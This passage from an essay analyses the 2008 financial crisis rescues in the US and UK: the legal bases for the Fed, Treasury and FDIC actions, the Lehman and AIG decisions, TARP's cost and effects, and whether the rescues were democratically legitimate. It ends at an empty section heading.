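The Treasury's guarantee of money market funds strayed furthest from the purpose of the law it relied on. The Gold Reserve Act had set up the Exchange Stabilization Fund to steady the dollar. By 2008 the act let the Treasury Secretary, with the president's approval, deal in gold, foreign exchange and other securities, consistent with America's international obligations on stable exchange rates. The Treasury wrote the guarantee as a promise to buy money market funds' assets at full book value, which brought it closer to the securities dealing that the act allowed.

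The link to the dollar was weaker. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the Treasury reasoned that a run would force the funds into fire sales, damaging the American economy and lowering the dollar's value. Almost any serious recession could hurt the dollar, so by this argument the Treasury could use the fund in nearly any economic emergency. It was also a poor forecast, because the dollar rose that autumn as investors around the world looked for safety, though officials could not have counted on that. The Clinton administration had stretched the fund in 1995 to lend to Mexico after Congress would not act, but Mexico at least had a currency crisis.

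In *To the Edge*, a study of law and legitimacy in the crisis, Wallach (2015) calls the Treasury's reading "fairly far-fetched" but notes that it met almost no criticism at the time. The October law that created TARP let the guarantee continue but barred the Treasury from using the fund that way again. Lawmakers evidently accepted the result but did not want to leave the power in place.

The FDIC guaranteed bank debt under an exception to a rule that had, since 1991, required it to handle each failed bank in the way that cost its insurance fund least. Following that rule often meant that large depositors and bondholders lost money. Congress allowed an exception when following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's governors had to recommend using the exception, and the Treasury Secretary had to agree after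 consulting the president.

The exception referred to the effects of following the rule for "an insured depository institution", which most naturally means one bank in trouble. In October 2008 the three agencies read it to cover the banking system as a whole. The FDIC then guaranteed new debt issued by healthy banks as well as weak ones, and by their parent companies, which it did not insure. The agencies could reply that the danger was system-wide, so helping one bank at a time would have been too little. But they had used a rule for handling failures to fund banks that had not failed. Alvarez and colleagues single out this programme as resting on a novel reading of the law. It stretched the law less than the money market guarantee did, because it dealt with banks and financial stability, as the exception did, and needed the consent of three agencies.

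### Freezing Landsbanki

Britain's most notorious use of emergency law in 2008 followed the wording of the law more closely than its reputation suggests. Landsbanki, a large Icelandic bank with about 300,000 British savers in its online brand, Icesave, collapsed in early October. Darling, the Chancellor, said Iceland's government had told him it did not intend to honour its obligations to the savers. On 8 October the UK Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in Britain so that nobody could move them to Iceland.

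The UK Treasury froze the assets of the Icelandic bank Landsbanki in 2008 under Part 2 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act, which Parliament had passed three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Despite the act's title, Part 2 was not limited to terrorism. The Treasury could freeze assets if it reasonably believed that a foreign government or overseas resident had taken, or was likely to take, action that would harm the UK economy or part of it. Part 2 had replaced a similar power from 1964 that also covered economic harm.

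Moving a failed bank's money out of reach of its British savers is a plausible example of such harm. The Treasury stretched the law more in its choice of target. Parliament had been thinking mainly of hostile groups and governments, and Landsbanki was a bankrupt business from an allied country. Icelanders were furious to find it on a Treasury web page that also listed al-Qaeda. The order would have lapsed after 28 days if both Houses of Parliament had not approved it. They did, and the Treasury lifted the freeze in June 2009. None of the American powers described here required a legislature to confirm their use within a month.

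### Whether the law prevented a rescue of Lehman

In most of these cases, officials wanted to act and found a legal way to do it. They say they also wanted to rescue Lehman but could find no legal way. If that is true, the law limited what they could do even in the worst week of the crisis.

Alvarez and colleagues give the officials' account. Barclays, a British bank, was interested in buying Lehman, but on Sunday 14 September it said it could not guarantee Lehman's debts until its own shareholders had voted. JPMorgan had given such a guarantee for Bear Stearns. Without one, Lehman's lenders would keep leaving while the sale went through, so the Fed would have had to guarantee Lehman's trades without limit or lend enough to keep the firm open. Nobody would endorse a loan, and firms that had studied Lehman's accounts that weekend reported large losses, so officials strongly doubted that Lehman's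 collateral would be enough to secure one.

On 23 September 2008, Bernanke told the Senate that Lehman's troubles had been well known and that officials judged that investors had had time to prepare. The claim that they lacked the legal authority to save Lehman became prominent only later. Bernanke wrote in his memoir that he and Paulson had been deliberately vague because admitting they could not save Lehman might have frightened markets further. That motive is believable, but the earliest public statements do not support the legal explanation.

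The economist Laurence Ball concluded in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman had enough acceptable collateral for the loans it would have needed. He found no sign that officials had compared the collateral with those needs before refusing to lend. He attributed the refusal to political pressure against another bailout, Paulson's influence and a failure to foresee the damage. William Cline and Joseph Gagnon of the Peterson Institute, an economic research centre, had defended the Fed in *Lehman Died, Bagehot Lives* (2013), arguing that Lehman was deeply insolvent and that refusing to lend therefore followed Bagehot's rule.

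Ball and the defenders of the Fed can both be partly right, because an insolvent firm can still offer good collateral. Suppose a firm has assets worth 95 and debts of 100. The central bank lends it 30 to repay lenders who are withdrawing their money, and takes 40 of its best assets as collateral. If the firm then fails, the central bank sells the collateral, keeps 30 and returns 10. The other creditors are owed 70 and have 65 of assets left to share, so they bear the whole loss of 5.

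In 2008, Section 13(3) required loans to be secured but did not mention solvency. Cline and Gagnon's argument therefore supports the decision not to lend to Lehman as policy better than it supports the claim that the law left no choice. Insolvency still mattered in practice, because the further Lehman's debts exceeded its assets, the more lenders would have left and the more collateral the Fed would have needed to replace their funding. A loan might also have only delayed Lehman's failure, although Ball argues that even a delay would have allowed a sale or a more orderly closure.

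The officials' legal case for not rescuing Lehman is strongest on the unlimited guarantee, since no fixed pool of collateral can secure a promise of unknown size. It is much weaker on an ordinary loan. Such a loan had to be secured to the New York Fed's satisfaction, which left the decision largely to officials. Two days after turning Lehman down, they took about a day to accept AIG's collateral. AIG did have more to offer, including shares in profitable insurance companies. But Ball's evidence makes it hard to accept that the law forbade any loan large enough to keep Lehman open for a few weeks. The law probably ruled out the rescue that officials had been planning with Barclays, but they had not properly tested whether a short-term loan was possible.

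### The AIG shares in court

The AIG loan led to the only court case that tested the Fed's reading of Section 13(3) at trial. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by Maurice Greenberg, AIG's chief executive until 2005, sued the government in 2011 for more than $20 billion, and over 274,000 other shareholders joined. Starr argued that the Fed could charge interest on an emergency loan but could not demand ownership of the borrower. The Fed has never taken shares in return for any other Section 13(3) loan.

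Starr International's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017) also argues that the Fed's governors never voted on a change to the deal's terms. They had voted for an outline under which the government would receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. The final contract instead gave the government preferred shares with immediate voting rights, and it recorded the payment for them as $500,000 plus the commitment to lend. By Starr's account, the change spared the government from paying about $30 billion to use the warrants. The petition is one side's argument, though it cites the trial judge's findings.

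After a 37-day trial, the US Court of Federal Claims ruled in June 2015 that the government had committed an "illegal exaction", meaning that it had taken property without legal authority. The court awarded AIG's shareholders no damages because it found that their shares would have been worth nothing without the loan.

Both sides appealed. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost, 2017), the appeal court ruled that the shareholders had no right to bring this claim. Starr had compared the deal to the government seizing four of every five shares the shareholders owned. The court disagreed because AIG had issued new shares, which reduced the value of all the old ones equally. Legally, that was an injury to the company, and AIG's board had already declined to sue. The court therefore set aside the 2015 finding without deciding whether taking the shares was legal. Another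 judge on the panel thought Section 13(3) did not prohibit it. On 26 March 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

Alvarez and colleagues accurately describe the challenge as unsuccessful, but its failure does not mean that the Fed won on the law. They argue that a power to lend includes a power to charge for risk, and that ordinary banks may accept a share of a risky borrower's profits. They also point out that the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed use incidental powers needed for the business of banking. These arguments support taking some payment in shares, but they are less persuasive for taking nearly four-fifths of a company, with voting rights, because that gives the lender control as well as compensation.

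The case showed that little could stop an agency from exceeding its powers in an emergency. The company that received the loan had strong reasons not to sue, and its shareholders could not sue in its place. Verret (2021), in *Sue the Fed*, argues that the Fed exceeded the limits of Section 13(3) in rescuing both Bear Stearns and AIG and suffered no legal penalty. Verret, a law professor who once led oversight of the Fed for a congressional committee, proposes giving private parties a right to sue over such loans.

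Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought the Fed's limited powers were the greater problem. In *What Legal Authority Does the Fed Need during a Financial Crisis?* (2017), he argued that a lender of last resort limited to secured loans cannot deal with a modern crisis, and that Congress should give it broader authority, including the power to buy assets. The Maiden Lane companies support his point, since the Fed went to great lengths to turn a purchase into a loan. An explicit power to buy would have let Congress set its terms in advance, but someone would still have had to enforce them, which Verret wants to do through lawsuits. Starr's case lasted more than six years, so a similar lawsuit could punish or deter an unlawful rescue but could not stop one that officials arrange overnight.

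## Did the rescue work, and what did it cost?

The panic stopped after the 2008 rescue, although investors did not fully trust the banks again until the spring of 2009. The economy very probably did better than it would have without the rescue, but the main estimates of how much better come from a single model. Taxpayers got most of their money back, but they had carried risks worth far more than the final accounts suggest.

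### How the panic ended

The standard measure of distrust between banks is the gap between the interest rate on three-month loans between banks (Libor) and the overnight index swap rate, which reflects what investors expect overnight rates to average over the same three months. A bank that lends for three months risks the borrower failing before repaying, so the gap widens when banks fear that other banks will fail. The figures below for March and October 2008 come from the St. Louis Fed (2008), and the others come from the Federal Reserve (2009).

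| Date | Gap, in percentage points | Extra interest on $100 million lent for three months |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2008 | About 0.7 | $175,000 |
| 17 March 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed | 0.83 | $208,000 |
| 10 October 2008 | 3.65 | $913,000 |
| First week of January 2009 | Below 1 | Less than $250,000 |
| 16 April 2009 | About 0.9 | $225,000 |

By January the worst was over, but the gap was still about as wide as when Bear Stearns collapsed. Two former advisers to President Bush, Edward Lazear and Keith Hennessey, later wrote that his administration had ended the panic before leaving office that month. The economics blog Econbrowser disputed this, pointing out that the gap between Libor and the rate on US Treasury bills, a similar measure, had fallen only to its level just before Lehman failed.

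The run on money market funds ended sooner. According to Judge, investors withdrew more than $170 billion in the week after the first fund broke the buck. The earlier figure of $300 billion is for funds that held mainly private debt, and many investors probably moved from those to funds that held government debt. No fund failed while the Treasury's guarantee was in place, and the Treasury collected more than $800 million in fees and paid no claims.

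It is much harder to say which measure deserves the credit. Several of the largest, from TARP to the guarantee of bank debt, came between 3 and 14 October, and the gap peaked partway through that period. Some of what officials did may also have made the panic worse. Judge cites a comparison showing that share prices fell 2.5 percent in the two weeks after Lehman's failure and nearly 25 percent in the two weeks after the House voted down Paulson's plan. The economist John Taylor blamed the frightening language that Paulson and Bernanke used to sell the plan, though the vote itself could also explain the steeper fall.

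Studies of a single programme give better evidence. One such programme was the Fed's lending to banks that bought asset-backed commercial paper from money market funds. The Fed lent more than $150 billion in ten days and lost nothing. Duygan-Bump and colleagues, whose research Judge reports, found that the loans reduced the strain on funds that held this paper and made it easier for them to keep buying it. This is good evidence about one facility, which the Fed's larger commercial paper scheme soon replaced.

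Judge's main criticism is that loans and guarantees were stopgaps. They gave officials time but did not fix the underlying problems, which were that banks had too little capital and investors could not tell which banks were in trouble. For example, the Fed first offered AIG $85 billion, but the government eventually paid out more than $184 billion, and the company lost over $100 billion in six quarters before it made a profit again.

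Regulators dealt with both problems in early 2009 through stress tests. They made the 19 largest banks estimate their losses over two years, including in a deep recession. Any bank that came up short had to raise capital from private investors or take it from the Treasury. Jeffrey Lacker, who led the Richmond Fed during the crisis, notes in *From the "Lender of Last Resort" to "Too Big to Fail" to "Financial System Savior"* (2024) that investors became willing to fund the banks again immediately after regulators published the results on 7 May. He partly credits the Treasury's accompanying promise not to buy shares in banks that could raise the money privately, because new investors no longer had to fear that the government would dilute their stakes.

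The Fed had no power to supply capital and the Treasury expected Congress to refuse, so officials can argue that they could not have used public money much earlier. But those limits do not explain why they did so little to make banks raise private money in the year before Lehman failed. Lacker points out that investors were still willing to supply it to large banks during that year.

### Whether the economy was better off

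The best-known estimate comes from *The Financial Crisis: Lessons for the Next One* (2015), by Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, and Mark Zandi, chief economist of the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. They used the firm's model of the American economy, a large set of equations based on past data, to simulate 2008 to mid-2015 without some of the government's policies. The difference between each simulation and what actually happened is their estimate of what those policies achieved. Every simulation still included the Fed's ordinary interest-rate cuts and automatic increases in spending on programs such as existing unemployment benefits.

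| Scenario | Fall in GDP, peak to trough | Jobs lost | Peak unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Just over 4% | About 8.5 million | 10% |
| Financial rescue but no stimulus | Almost 6% | Almost 11 million | Almost 11% |
| Stimulus but no financial rescue | 6.5% | Over 12.5 million | Nearly 12.5% |
| No special measures at all | Nearly 14% | Over 17 million | Just under 16% |

The stimulus here means tax cuts and extra public spending, mostly from a law that Congress passed in February 2009. The row without the financial rescue is more relevant to what the agencies did than the 14 percent figure that people tend to quote. Besides the emergency measures of autumn 2008, that row removes the stress tests and the Fed's purchases of trillions of dollars of bonds over the following years.

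The estimates for separate policies also do not add up to the total. For 2011, Blinder and Zandi found that the financial measures raised GDP by 5.6 percent and the stimulus by 3.3 percent, which adds up to 8.9 percent, but their estimate for all the policies together is 16.3 percent. Most of the difference comes from equations in which one policy makes another more effective. For example, tax credits for homebuyers support house prices, which reduces banks' mortgage losses and lets them lend more.

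Critics object that the model assumes much of what it is supposed to test. In its equations, banks relax their lending standards when they have more capital, and business investment rises when lending standards relax, so a simulation in which the Treasury puts capital into banks will always show a benefit. The size of that benefit depends on past data, which included nothing like October 2008. Most studies of the Fed's bond purchases, for example, found that the first round had the largest effect because it calmed a panic, but Blinder and Zandi themselves say their model cannot produce that result because of how it is built.

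They accept the objection for the stimulus, agreeing that they could have produced their earlier estimates before Congress passed it. They respond by citing studies that compared states which received different amounts of stimulus money, most of which found effects of about the size the model predicts. This is a good answer for the stimulus, but these studies don't measure the effects of the bank rescue.

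Similar comparisons between banks are harder. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) counts 707 institutions that received capital under the main programme, which was meant for viable institutions. If they did better than banks that were turned away, they may have been healthier to begin with. The banks that received nothing also benefited from a calmer market, so their performance is not evidence of what would have happened without a rescue. Veronesi and Zingales (2011) avoided some of these difficulties by measuring how the announcement changed the value of the largest banks' shares and debts. They estimated a gain of $131 billion at a cost to taxpayers of $25 billion to $47 billion. Their result suggests the rescue prevented some costly bankruptcies, but it covers only the gain to the banks' investors and leaves out effects on the wider economy.

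Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Blinder and Zandi note that GDP fell by 4.1 percent in the United States, 6 percent in Britain and 6.9 percent in Germany, and they credit the American response for the smaller decline. But Britain offered its banks capital before the United States did and still had the deeper recession.

There is still a strong case that the rescue helped, because the alternative was to let runs continue through banks, money market funds and the commercial paper market at once. The model's exact figures are much less certain. The model also compares the rescue with doing nothing, while many critics wanted a different rescue, in which the banks' lenders took more of the losses.

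### What taxpayers paid

TARP's net cost was about $31 billion, according to the final official figure. The Congressional Budget Office (2024), which estimates the cost of federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Treasury paid out $444 billion of the original $700 billion and received the last repayment in September 2023. Phillip Swagel, the office's director and co-author of the "Break the Glass" memo, signed the report. GAO, which audited the programme every year, reached almost the same total and broke it down as follows.

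| Recipient | Paid out | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, through the main capital programme | $204.9 billion | Gain of $16.3 billion |
| Other support for financial firms and credit markets | $59.1 billion | Gain of $11.4 billion |
| Community development lenders | $0.6 billion | Loss of $0.1 billion |
| AIG | $67.8 billion | Loss of $15.2 billion |
| Carmakers | $79.7 billion | Loss of $12.1 billion |
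| Homeowners | $31.4 billion | Loss of $31.4 billion |
| Total | $443.5 billion | Loss of $31.1 billion |

The Treasury's loss on AIG becomes a gain of about $2.3 billion if the accounts include the shares at issue in the Starr lawsuit, which the Treasury sold for $17.5 billion.

Nobody could have counted on this outcome. HousingWire reported that the Congressional Budget Office at one point expected TARP to cost as much as $356 billion, and that 17 months after the programme began it still expected a cost of $109 billion. The office now says the result was near the low end of what seemed possible at the start.

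A small loss, or even a profit, can be a poor measure of what taxpayers gave. Suppose the Treasury promises to cover up to $5 billion of losses on a bank's assets, with a one in ten chance of having to pay it all and otherwise nothing. The promise will cost $500 million on average. A private insurer would charge more, perhaps $800 million, because it would have to pay out in a deep recession, when money is hardest to find. If the Treasury charges the bank only $300 million, the $500 million difference between the two prices is a subsidy. Yet nine times out of ten the losses never happen, and the Treasury records a profit of $300 million. The odds and prices here are invented, but the Treasury did promise to cover $5 billion of losses at Citigroup and never had to pay.

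The economist Deborah Lucas applied this reasoning to the whole American rescue in *The financial crisis bailouts* (2019). She estimated the fair-value cost of each measure at about the time the government took it, counting the bad outcomes that were possible as well as the outcome that occurred. The total was $498 billion. *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), the published version of the study, puts this at about 3.5 percent of American GDP in 2009.

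| Measure | Fair-value cost |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $311 billion |
| TARP | $90 billion |
| Federal Housing Administration mortgage guarantees | $60 billion |
| Federal Reserve lending | $21 billion |
| FDIC guarantees | $10 billion |
| Small Business Lending Fund | $6 billion |

The choice of method matters most for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. By 2014 the Treasury had paid them $187 billion and received $245 billion in dividends, which looks like a profit of $58 billion. Lucas puts the cost of the same rescue at $311 billion because she includes the risk the Treasury took on in 2009, when nobody knew how far house prices would fall or how many borrowers would default.

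Lucas's method is the right way to judge the decision when officials made it, while the cash figures show what taxpayers ended up paying. Some economists would object to the method because a government can borrow cheaply and wait for prices to recover, so it should not value risk as a frightened investor would. Lucas replies that taxpayers, like shareholders, must cover any losses, through higher taxes or lower spending, probably during a recession. Lucas's total is less reliable because more than three-fifths of it comes from one valuation of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, made when the housing market was close to its worst.

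The Fed and the FDIC account for only $31 billion of the $498 billion, or about 6 percent, although the Fed put trillions of dollars at risk. Many of the Fed's loans were short-term and backed by plenty of collateral. TARP money would also have absorbed the first losses on some of its riskier lending, so part of the Fed's risk is counted under TARP. Most of the cost came from programmes that Congress had approved, including the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a law passed in July 2008.

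According to Lucas, the biggest gains when the rescues happened went to those who had lent to the rescued firms without collateral, above all holders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac debt. In June 2009, China alone held $454 billion of long-term debt from American agencies of this kind. Shareholders gained less than most people think, because many lost nearly everything.

The $498 billion is therefore mostly a transfer from taxpayers to lenders, not a loss to the whole economy. Even if the financial measures had only a quarter of the effect that Blinder and Zandi estimate, they added about $500 billion to output from 2009 to 2011 alone. The rescue could have been well worth it for the country but still a bad deal for taxpayers, because lenders might have borne more of the losses with the same result. Such deals are still hard to judge because, as Lucas found in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts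 Cost the Government?* (2024), governments continue to under-report the cost of guarantees, including those they gave during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Whether it encouraged more risk

Lacker argues that the rescue taught lenders to expect another one. He cites estimates by Richmond Fed economists that the share of the financial industry's debt that the government backed rose from 44.8 percent in 1999 to 65.3 percent in 2009. The formally guaranteed share fell slightly, from 26.5 to 23.3 percent, while the share that the government had never promised to protect, but probably would, rose from 18.3 to 42 percent. Estimates of this second share depend on the economists' judgement of what officials would do, and some of the growth may have come before 2008. But the 2009 figure includes $3.3 trillion in money market funds, which the government had not protected before the crisis.

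Lacker also thinks moral hazard made the crisis itself worse. Lehman sold $4 billion of new shares in April 2008, a few weeks after the Bear Stearns rescue, and investors wanted more than three times as many as it offered. Lehman could have raised much more capital, and Lacker suspects it chose not to because it expected the Fed to help if things went wrong. This is plausible, but selling more shares would also have reduced the stakes of Lehman's existing owners, which gave it another reason to hold back.

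Blinder and Zandi accept that the rescue created moral hazard but argue that officials had to weigh possible future harm against an immediate catastrophe. They also offer evidence that the problem later shrank. Investors can buy insurance against a bank's failure to repay its debts, which should be cheap if they expect the government to rescue the bank. Insuring $10 million of a very large bank's debt cost about $20,000 a year between 2004 and 2007, and over $60,000 by 2015. But Blinder and Zandi also say that investors before the crisis ignored or underpriced risk of every kind, which weakens this evidence. The price could have risen because investors had learned that banks can fail, even if they still expected a rescue.

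Later events support Lacker on what officials do, but are less clear on what investors expect. The smallest ordinary bank in the 2009 stress tests had $142 billion in assets, or about $198 billion in 2023 dollars. Silicon Valley Bank had about $212 billion when it failed in March 2023, and the authorities protected even its uninsured depositors. But those depositors had rushed to withdraw their money, and they would have had little reason to if they had been sure of a rescue.

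Lacker concedes that by January 2009 it may have been reasonable to deal with the crisis first and worry about incentives later. His stronger complaint is that in August 2007 the Fed began urging banks to borrow from it instead of letting them bear the cost of protecting themselves. The Fed could have tried restraint then at much less risk.

### Banks and homeowners

The Treasury first announced $50 billion of TARP money to help people keep their homes, and spent $31.4 billion. By GAO's count, this helped 3.3 million homeowners, at an average of about $9,500 each. Another program did even less. In 2008 Congress allowed the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, to guarantee up to $300 billion of new loans for struggling borrowers if lenders first reduced what the borrowers owed. Lucas calculated that lenders might have been expected to refinance about $17 billion of mortgages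 this way, but the real figure was much lower because few lenders agreed to take the loss.

In the final accounts, aid to homeowners was TARP's largest cost, while the government made a profit on its aid to banks. Homeowners received grants they were not expected to repay, but banks received far more money, at a time when they could not have raised it elsewhere. The government therefore did not necessarily treat homeowners more generously.

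Blinder and Zandi agree that the government should have done more to prevent foreclosures, and call the main programme underfinanced and badly managed. In its defence, they argue that officials sought the largest and fastest benefit to the economy, and that other Americans would not have been better off if the banks had failed. They are probably right, but the government could have saved the banks and also done more for homeowners, for instance by requiring banks that took public capital to reduce some borrowers' debts.

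### The years before the rescue

All these estimates start after the damage had begun. Blinder and Zandi take the housing bubble and the banks' thin capital as given in their simulations, although they say policymakers had failed to stop the bubble and regulated the financial system too lightly. They credit the financial measures with 4.9 million jobs by 2011, but the recession still destroyed about 8.5 million. The Fed and other agencies that ran the rescue had also been responsible for supervising many of the firms that got into trouble, and no model can show how many of those jobs better supervision would have saved.

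If Lacker is right, the agencies' part in causing the crisis was larger still. He traces the problem to the mid-1960s, when the Fed began lending to failing banks in ways that spared their uninsured lenders from losses. By his account, each rescue made short-term lending to big financial firms safer, and this was the kind of lending that creditors pulled back in 2008.

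## Was the rescue undemocratic?

A rescue can leave a country better off even if its citizens never agreed to it. Ryan Cooper's *The quiet authoritarianism of the bank bailout* (The Week, 2018) is the angriest version of the complaint that the public never agreed to the 2008 rescue. He accused Paulson, Bernanke and Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed and later Treasury Secretary, of protecting financiers like themselves while keeping the public and its representatives out of the way.

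Without the accusations about motive, the objection has four premises:

1. The rescue moved money and risk from some groups of people to others.
2. In a democracy, decisions of that kind belong to elected bodies.
3. The officials who made the decisions had not won an election.
4. They acted in secret, or where nobody could review what they did.

Few measures fit all four. The British government's offer to buy bank shares put a great deal of risk on taxpayers, but elected ministers made the decision and announced it in public.

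### Who got the help

On 19 September 2008, a saver with $200,000 in a money market fund could expect the Treasury to guarantee all of it if the fund joined the scheme, while deposit insurance covered only half of the same amount in a single bank account. Wallach calls favouring people who happened to hold fund shares that day "a monstrosity in terms of equity", although he also thinks the cut-off was obviously sensible.

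Foreign-owned companies issued 68 percent of the paper that the Fed's commercial paper facility bought. The heaviest users were three European banks, UBS, Dexia and Barclays, which qualified through their American subsidiaries. The public learned this only after the facility had closed in 2010.

Officials can reply that almost everything a central bank does helps some people at the expense of others. If interest rates fall by one percentage point, a saver with $100,000 loses about $1,000 a year, and someone who owes $100,000 at a floating rate gains about as much. Hardly anyone wants legislators to vote on every rate change. Dan Katz and Stephen Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve’s Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, answer that a rate cut affects every credit market, whereas an emergency lending programme makes officials decide who can borrow, at what price and against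 what collateral. The difference is partly one of degree, since lower rates help housebuilders more than software firms, but they do so without anyone at the Fed having to choose housebuilders.

The rescue favoured some groups, and officials chose them, but most of the redistribution happened under laws that Congress had passed. By Deborah Lucas's estimates, the Fed and the FDIC accounted for only about 6 percent of the American rescue's fair-value cost. The complaint about redistribution therefore applies most to TARP and the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which legislators had authorised, and less to the loans that unelected officials made on their own.

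### What elected politicians had agreed to

Congress had also authorised the Fed's loans, in the sense that it had passed Section 13(3). But its leaders in 2008 had little idea what their predecessors had agreed to. On the evening of 16 September, Paulson and Bernanke met them to explain the AIG loan. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, told the two men not to say that Congress had approved it. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, asked whether the Fed had $80 billion to lend, and Bernanke answered that it had $800 billion. By Frank's account, most of those present learned only then how much the Fed could do. Frank soon said that nobody unelected "should have $800 billion to spend as he sees fit".

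Frank exaggerated, because the Fed could lend the money against security but not spend it. Still, the episode weakens the usual defence that the Fed was using powers Congress had delegated to it. That delegation gave the loans a legal basis, but it is poor evidence that the elected politicians of 2008 had consented to them.

The FDIC went further against the wishes of Congress. It had pressed lawmakers for a much larger increase in deposit insurance than they were willing to grant. On 3 October, Congress raised the limit from $100,000 to $250,000 per account. Eleven days later, with the agreement of the Fed and the Treasury, the FDIC removed the limit for business accounts that paid no interest. Officials could cite the worsening panic and European governments' new unlimited guarantees, but they were unelected and had overridden a limit that Congress had just set.

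Paul Tucker has tried to say what a legislature may properly hand over. Tucker ran the Bank of England's market operations in 2008 and later became a deputy governor, so he writes as someone who held such powers. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argues that an agency should have independence from day-to-day politics only under certain conditions. The main ones are:

- Legislators can state the goal clearly enough to tell whether the agency is meeting it.
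- The public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled.
- Politicians left in charge would be tempted to abandon the policy for short-term gain.
- The agency's tools are likely to work, and experts outside it can judge how well it uses them.
- The agency will not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses, or about a society's values.
- The legislature is able to oversee the agency's work.

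Setting interest rates to keep inflation near a target meets these conditions fairly well. Lending to sound banks against good collateral comes close, because legislators can fix most of the terms in advance, and Tucker wants those terms to rule out loans to fundamentally insolvent firms. Taking four-fifths of AIG is much harder to square with the conditions. So is choosing which countries' central banks may have dollars, since that also meant choosing which countries to leave without them. Putting public capital into banks clearly fails the condition about winners and losers, but elected politicians made that decision in both the United States and Britain.

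Elected politicians took part in other decisions too. President Bush approved the money market guarantee, and Darling authorised the Bank of England's support for Northern Rock. But presidential approval gave the American measures only modest democratic backing. Bush had about four months left in office, could not run again and had an approval rating of around 30 percent. He stayed in the background while Paulson presented the plan for TARP, and several members of Congress complained that he was leaving them to defend it to the public.

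### The secret loans to RBS and HBOS

In Britain the main problem was secrecy. The Bank of England began emergency lending to HBOS on 1 October 2008 and to Royal Bank of Scotland on 7 October. At the peak, on 17 October, the two banks owed the Bank £61.6 billion, more than the £50 billion of capital the government was publicly offering the whole industry. They had repaid everything by mid-January 2009. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, told a committee of MPs about the loans on 24 November 2009.

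The Bank had a strong reason to keep quiet about the loans at first. After the run on Northern Rock, announcing that two much larger banks needed the same help could have started the run the loans were meant to prevent. Darling also knew about the lending, and the UK Treasury agreed to cover losses on part of it, so the Bank did not act alone.

But other people were making decisions without knowing about the loans. On 19 November 2008, shareholders of Lloyds TSB voted to buy HBOS, which then owed the Bank of England about £25 billion. Some of them later sued, and in 2019 the High Court in London found that Lloyds should have disclosed that HBOS was receiving emergency support. The shareholders still lost, because they could not show that disclosure would have changed the result. Parliament also had no chance to question a risk the government had taken on the public's behalf.

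Fear of a run explains the Bank's silence in October 2008 well. It explains less well why the silence continued for ten months after the banks had repaid the money, especially later in 2009, when the panic was over. The Bank could also have told a few senior MPs in confidence from the start.

The Fed was only partly secretive about its swap lines, which are Cooper's main American example of secrecy. He says officials kept them as obscure as they could, but the Fed announced the lines publicly, including when it removed the limits on the largest ones. It did not announce which countries it had turned down, and it resisted naming the banks that borrowed from its other programmes. An American who read the financial press could have known that the swap lines existed and how large they might become, but could not have judged whether the Fed had chosen fairly.

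### What changed when Congress voted

TARP is a useful contrast because officials had to ask for it in public. The three-page draft that Paulson sent to Congress on 20 September would have let the Treasury Secretary hold up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets at any one time. It would also have barred courts and administrative agencies from reviewing the Secretary's decisions.

Members of both parties called the Treasury's draft a blank cheque. Paulson told senators that it was only a starting point and that it would have been presumptuous for the Treasury to write the oversight rules for Congress. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the draft, which did address oversight by barring courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions.

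On 29 September the House rejected a much longer version by 228 votes to 205. Two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed their own president's plan, as did 95 Democrats. The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points, then its largest one-day fall in points. The Senate added tax cuts and other provisions to attract votes, including a tax break for makers of children's wooden arrows, and passed the bill by 74 to 25 on 1 October. The House passed it two days later by 263 to 171.

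| | Paulson's draft | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | No review | Review of arbitrary decisions, with tight limits on orders to stop the Treasury |
| Release of the money | All of it available at once | In stages, so that Congress could vote to block the second half |
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Also any other financial instrument it judged necessary for stability, after consulting the Fed's chair |
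| Oversight | Reports to Congress | Fuller reports, audits by GAO, a special inspector general and a congressional panel |
| Losses | No provision | A plan for recovering any loss after five years |

The vote therefore produced more checks, but it also gave the Treasury more power than Paulson had asked for. He used that power on 12 October, nine days after the law passed, when he told other senior officials that the first $250 billion would go toward buying bank shares because buying mortgage assets would take too long.

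Many legislators felt cheated. Gary Ackerman, a Democrat from New York, called the change the second-largest bait and switch in history, after the case for invading Iraq. Others, including several members of the Congressional Black Caucus, had voted for the bill because they expected it to prevent foreclosures.

The evidence does not support the charge of deceit. The law plainly allowed the Treasury to buy shares, Frank had pointed this out to the House before the second vote, and leaders of both parties approved the change before Paulson made it. But the change was convenient, because Swagel acknowledged, according to Wallach, that House Republicans might have overwhelmingly opposed the plan as nationalisation if the Treasury had asked for bank shares from the beginning. Swagel attributed the outcome to luck. If he was right, Congress had knowingly granted a broad power, but its vote is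 little evidence of whether a majority wanted the Treasury to use that power to buy shares.

The rescue of the carmakers is harder to defend. In December 2008 Congress considered a separate bill to support them but did not pass it. President Bush lent TARP money to General Motors and Chrysler anyway, reasoning that firms that also made car loans counted as "financial institutions". Bush was elected, yet he came closer to defying the legislature than the Fed ever did, so replacing technocrats with elected leaders would not have removed this problem.

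### Whether legislatures and courts can restrain a rescue

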